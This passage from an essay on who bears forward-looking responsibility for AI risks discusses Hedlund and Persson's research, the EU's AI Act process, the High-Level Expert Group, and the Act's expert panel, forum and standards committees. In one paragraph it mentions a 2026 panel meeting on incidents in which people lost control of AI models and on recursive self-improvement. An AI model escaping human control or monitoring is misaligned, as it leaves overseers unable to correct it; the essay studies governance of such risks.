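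One member of the Delphi panel argued that the affected public has too little leverage to reduce the risks, and that making it responsible would misplace accountability and reinforce the harm. Persson and Hedlund took a different view in 2021, when they wanted vulnerable people to share the responsibility so that they would keep their say. The two views are compatible if Persson and Hedlund use "responsibility" to mean a share in decisions and the panellist uses it to mean a duty to fix the problem. But then Persson and Hedlund would have to give up part of their claim that the share and the duty belong together.

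The panel's ratings cannot settle this because the researchers' definition of responsibility combined three things in one score: an actor's obligation to lead efforts against a risk, its skills and resources for doing so, and how much it causes or contributes to the harm. A developer could get a 5 for having made the dangerous system or for being able to repair it, and a regulator could get a 5 without having caused any harm. The researchers acknowledge that they did not distinguish between who could act, who should act, and whose action would be decisive.

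The numbers also do not represent the opinion of everyone who works on AI. Some of the specialists nominated themselves, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Seeing other people's answers may have drawn some panellists towards the majority, as well as giving them better reasons. The researchers think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data would not resolve.

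They also doubt that the highest-rated actors will do what the panel expects. A developer that slows down to work on safety bears the burden of the delay alone, while everybody shares the benefit, and competition gives companies a reason to press governments for weaker rules. A company can use the German professor's argument that if it holds back, somebody else will go ahead. It has a lot of influence over its own product but may have much less over what the whole industry builds. A government can remove that excuse by binding all the competitors at once, which is a good reason to rate governments as high as developers.

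### Whether agreement supports the principle

Many of these people connect responsibility with influence. Hedlund and Persson's respondents did so directly, while the German researchers denied responsibility where they saw no control. These views match the philosophical principle but do not show that it is right, since people can agree on an unfair division of labour, especially when those who would object are not consulted. Hedlund and Persson present their study more modestly, as a contribution to a dialogue between AI governance and AI ethics.

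Agreement does have practical value, because a division of labour also has to seem fair to those who carry it out. If influential people already think that influence brings responsibility, a government that assigns duties on this basis may meet less resistance. This is uncertain, because people can accept a principle in an interview without giving anything up. The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson are stronger evidence of conviction, since both gave up a job.

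Considered judgements can also count as evidence in ethics, where philosophers often test a principle by asking whether its implications for particular cases seem right. The useful cases are those in which influence and the other grounds for responsibility point to different parties. Suppose a laboratory publishes a dangerous model that anyone can download, and then goes bankrupt. Its former engineers created the risk but can no longer do much about it, whereas a government that had no part in creating it can still limit the damage. If people who know the field mostly gave the forward-looking task to the government, even when they blamed the engineers, that would be some support for influence as a separate ground. General approval of the principle is much weaker support, because respondents may not have considered what it implies.

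Tying responsibility to influence has at least one awkward consequence, which is that a person could escape responsibility by giving up influence, for example by moving to a job where nobody asks for advice about AI. Persson and Hedlund could partly answer this, since they hold that people may have a duty to become more able, and a duty to acquire influence would be odd without some duty to keep it. But Frances Haugen gained influence by leaving Facebook, so the duty cannot simply be to stay in one's job.

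## Experts in the making and running of the EU's AI rules

Experts can also gain influence by advising a government. In their joint article on AI experts, Hedlund and Persson use the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group as an example. Advisers don't make the final decision, so Hedlund and Persson don't hold them formally responsible for it afterwards. But they do hold advisers morally responsible for the quality of their contributions and for what they recommend, in addition to their duty to inform. They also note that advisers often play a political role in practice, even when politicians officially want only their knowledge.

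Hedlund did the detailed work on the EU alone. Lund University's list of her publications includes several works on AI with Persson, but none of these is about EU governance. Her main study, *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (Hedlund, 2022), covers 16 documents that EU institutions and their expert groups produced between May 2016 and April 2021, when the Commission proposed the law that became the AI Act. She picked out the passages on risks and duties and asked who was supposed to do what, and on what grounds.

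Hedlund considered three grounds for responsibility in particular: position, contribution and benefit. She and Persson also used position as a ground for experts' responsibility. Contribution makes those who caused a harm responsible for repairing it. Benefit is the "beneficiary pays" rule, which she and Persson had left out of their article on individuals. Hedlund thinks this rule is morally defensible but hard to apply, because nobody can estimate the future benefits of AI.

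Documents are good evidence of which duties officials proposed and how they justified them, but published texts rarely include the arguments that led to changes in them, so it is hard to tell who persuaded whom. Hedlund chose early documents because the way a problem is first framed often influences what legislators later consider.

### Duties for those best placed to act

The European Parliament began the process in 2016 by urging the Commission to propose rules for autonomous machines. The Commission started work in 2017, appointed the High-Level Expert Group in 2018 and published a White Paper outlining possible rules in 2020. It wrote there that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk, which is the position principle almost word for word. Developers, for example, are best placed during a system's development. The 2021 proposal required providers, the companies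 that put AI on the market, to keep monitoring high-risk systems after selling them.

Hedlund asks whether such duties are a burden or an asset to those who have them. Monitoring costs a company money, at least at first, but the company can also use it in its marketing. A duty to make data and processes traceable is mostly a burden on developers, who lacked good tools for it. "Ethics by design" is more of an asset, because it gives developers influence over values. Hedlund finds this influence more worrying because most developers are men and a few big companies dominate the market. She wants to encourage developers to feel responsible for the good of society.

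She argues that, in general, vague duties give experts more power than specific ones. An engineer who must keep a record of training data has little discretion, whereas one who must make a system fair has a lot. Legislators could therefore limit experts' power by writing more specific duties, if they know enough to write them.

### Competition first

Hedlund also concludes that competition was the primary value in the process. In 2016 the Parliament said only that Europe "could" become a global leader in AI. By 2017 the Commission wanted the EU "to stay in the lead" and insisted that no measure should stifle innovation. Later documents presented ethics itself as a competitive advantage, which the High-Level Expert Group called "responsible competitiveness". Hedlund sees a possible conflict of duties, because a small company that has to manage risks may become less competitive, and a company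 expected to help Europe compete may have less capacity to make its AI ethical.

The wording alone is modest evidence of what officials valued most, because someone who cared mainly about ethics might also talk about competitiveness to win over sceptical governments. The change to the timetable is better evidence. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and border control, and August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. The Commission described the Omnibus as part of an agenda to boost Europe's competitiveness.

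The delay fits Hedlund's reading, though the same law added new prohibitions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported at the end of July that the amendments were in force and expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August.

### The risk that dropped out

Hedlund's third case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most tasks. In 2017 the Commission declined to deal with "speculative" issues. The High-Level Expert Group still warned in its draft guidelines of December 2018 that self-improving AGI might make it hard for humans to keep responsibility. In the final version, four months later, the group wrote that some people considered AGI a long-term concern and many others thought it unrealistic. The 2021 proposal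 dealt with concerns that one could "reasonably" anticipate in the near future.

Hedlund attributes the change mainly to political actors. At a Commission workshop, several member states had complained that debates about "killer robots" were hindering useful AI. She adds that politicians prefer problems they can affect before the next election, and that the industry representatives probably preferred to discuss products they were already working on. These explanations are plausible, but the documents show only that the warning became weaker. Hedlund thinks dropping the subject was a mistake even if AGI was very unlikely, because the stakes were high. She considers a ban or public funding for safe AGI, but doubts either would restrain developers who ignored it.

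### A university's advice

Hedlund also took part in the process she was studying. In June 2021 Lund University sent the Swedish government its opinion on the proposed law. The legal scholar Johan Axhamn drafted the opinion with help from Hedlund and five other colleagues, but not Persson. In the opinion, *Yttrande över Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler*, Axhamn (2021) supported stricter rules for riskier uses. He objected that the definition of AI covered almost any software, and proposed adding "autonomy" to it. He also wanted clearer rules on traceability, so that people could find out afterwards where an error arose, and tighter limits on the Commission's power to amend the lists of AI techniques and high-risk systems by itself.

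The university doubted that training data could ever be complete and free of errors, as the draft required, and warned that companies might collect more sensitive data while trying to comply. It also welcomed the boost common rules might give the EU's competitiveness. Hedlund criticises that priority in her own article, so the opinion cannot be taken as a statement of her views.

The final Act does define an AI system as one that operates with some degree of autonomy, but that doesn't prove that the EU listened to Lund University. The university itself pointed out that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already had autonomy in its definition.

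### Three ethicists out of 52

The High-Level Expert Group had a more direct route to the Commission. By Hedlund's count, 23 of its 52 members came from the AI industry, nine were academics with doctorates in AI development, and eight were academics from the social sciences or humanities. Only three of those eight were ethicists. Hedlund and Persson had written that most of the group were technical experts by their definition, but that depends on how many of the industry members had first-hand technical knowledge, since companies can also send non-technical staff, such as lawyers.

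The group produced ethics guidelines, a definition of AI, and recommendations on policy and investment. On the day the final guidelines appeared in April 2019, Thomas Metzinger, one of the three ethicists, called them "ethics washing made in Europe" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to make a business look acceptable, often in the hope of avoiding binding rules.

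The membership figures and the weakened passage on AGI give the charge some support. But the passage could have changed for other reasons, for example because some academics in the group really thought AGI was unrealistic. If anyone wanted the guidelines to prevent binding rules, that did not work, since the Commission used them as a basis for the law it proposed two years later.

Hedlund returned to the group in a later article on "ethicisation", the tendency to frame policy problems as ethical ones. She distinguishes ethics expertise from moral expertise. An expert in ethics can explain what follows from different moral theories, much as an epidemiologist can explain how a disease spreads. A moral expert would know which judgement is right. Hedlund doesn't think a democracy should leave such judgements to experts, even if there are objective moral truths, because people would still disagree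 about who knew them.

On her account, ethicisation can go wrong in two ways. Under-reliance means officials ask for ethical advice and then ignore it or use it as an alibi. Her precedent is the EU's law on biotechnology patents, which took from 1988 to 1998 to pass because many people objected to patents on human genes. The Commission set up an ethics group that helped make the law acceptable, though only one of its first six members was a philosopher. Over-reliance means people assume the experts have dealt with everything that matters. In one review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, 70 contained no principle on environmental sustainability, an omission a trusting reader could easily overlook.

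Hedlund treats the shortage of ethicists in the High-Level Expert Group as a possible sign of both problems. The Commission may not have cared enough about ethics to appoint more than three, or it may have trusted three to supply all the ethics the group needed. The membership list is consistent with either explanation, and Hedlund accepts that it doesn't show how much influence the three had. Minutes or interviews with members would be better evidence.

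### Sixty experts who can raise an alarm

The AI Act has since given experts a permanent role. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under *Article 68* of the Act, the Panel's members must have scientific or technical expertise in AI and be independent of every AI provider. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), also allow for expertise in fundamental rights and equality.

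These rules address part of the complaint about the High-Level Expert Group. Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish their interests. According to the European Commission, most of the 60 members work in academia. They include Yoshua Bengio.

The Panel advises the AI Office on how to test and classify general-purpose AI models, and it can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous one. An alert needs a majority of the members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, and under the European Commission's *Article 90* it "may" use its powers but doesn't have to. A third of the members can also back a request for information from a company, which the office may refuse as unnecessary or disproportionate. Members can prepare an alert on their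 own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

On paper, these experts have little power to decide anything, which matches Hedlund and Persson's view of advisers quite well. If the Panel gives a good warning and the AI Office closes the case, the Panel has done its duty and the office is answerable for the result. A single member who saw confidential evidence of a danger and lost the vote would be in a harder position. They could not easily follow Frances Haugen's example, because members promise not to disclose such information.

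Even so, the Panel may have more influence than its formal powers suggest. An official who ignored an alert from 31 leading researchers would have to explain why if the model later caused harm. Records could eventually provide some evidence of the Panel's influence. The AI Office has to tell the board of national representatives about the Panel's requests for information and how it decided on them. The Commission has to publish the Panel's opinions, except where that would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests. If the AI Office usually did what the Panel asked, the Panel would probably have real influence, though the two might simply agree.

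On 9 October 2026 the Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build better AI. The High-Level Expert Group had raised much the same concern in 2018 before playing it down. If Hedlund is right that politicians were mainly responsible for dropping it, more expert influence might have been better for safety in this case. That is awkward for anyone who, like Persson and Hedlund, wants both safety and democracy, because representatives of elected governments were among those who set the subject aside.

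### The Forum and the standards

The Advisory Forum is closer to the broad participation Hedlund asks for. The European Commission selected the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. The Commission's *Article 67* requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights also has a permanent seat.

The Forum writes its opinions at the request of the Commission or the board, whereas the Panel can issue an alert without being asked. This gives the Panel, the more technical body, more power to set the agenda. In Hedlund's terms this matters a great deal, because whoever defines a problem influences which solutions people consider. An organisation of job applicants, for example, might get a seat on the Forum and still have to wait for the Commission or the board to ask about recruitment software.

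Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The law can require the company to control the risk of discrimination, but someone has to specify how to measure that risk and how large a difference between groups is acceptable. These details will come largely from technical standards. The EU has given the work of writing them to private standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards. Both are also permanent members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum.

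Furendal, a researcher at Stockholm University, finds in *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* that corporate representatives make up more than half of the joint committee writing the standards for the Act, including people from Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. Taking part is often too expensive for other groups, and the public can see little of the work. Furendal doesn't object in principle to delegating decisions to experts, since many countries leave interest rates to central bank experts. He asks whether the experts are free of vested interests, whether they reason soundly and include the relevant knowledge, and whether their authority is properly balanced against democratic accountability.

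By those tests, the standards committee is a bigger worry than the Scientific Panel. The Panel's members must be independent of AI companies and can only advise, while many of the committee's members work for such companies and write the benchmarks for complying with the law. Heather Douglas's point about error also applies here. A stricter test for discrimination will reject some harmless software, a looser one will let harmful software through, and the committee can't decide which mistake is worse from statistics alone. The committee's work began after the period Hedlund's study covers, but it is the clearest example of the problem she identified, in which a vague duty gives power to the people who fill in the details.

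### Is this technocracy?

Internet Policy Review's *Regulating AI without the people* criticises a "technocratic drift" in which technical experts dominate EU policy on AI and the communities it affects, such as immigrants and rural populations, have few chances to object. It describes the consultations on the AI Act as largely inaccessible. *From Technocracy to Democracy* also treats the Act as technocratic and examines whether soft-law tools such as harmonised standards can make up for the lack of democratic control.

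The European Commission's *Recital 151* makes the official case for expertise, which is that the AI Office needs independent experts to help it monitor general-purpose AI, and that national authorities should be able to call on them too. This argument is strong because officials who can't evaluate a model themselves have to rely on the company that built it, and members of parliament are in no better position. Removing the experts would probably give more power to the companies and little to the public.

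The argument does not extend to deciding which risks are worth taking, or to letting companies write the tests for their own products. The critics are therefore most convincing on the standards and on who gets to raise a problem. Paying civil society groups to attend standards meetings, or letting the Forum publish opinions without being asked, would address some of their objections without making the AI Office less competent.

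Experts also disagree about the future of the rules. In mid-2024, researchers questioned 29 European AI experts in a two-round Policy Delphi, which looks for disagreements as well as consensus. They asked how probable, desirable and important various future policies were, to find out where the experts saw tensions in the EU's approach and whether it could keep up with the technology. Asking about probability and desirability separately is useful because an expert who predicts weak enforcement may not want it. Experts' technical knowledge gives them much of an advantage over other citizens only in judging what is probable.
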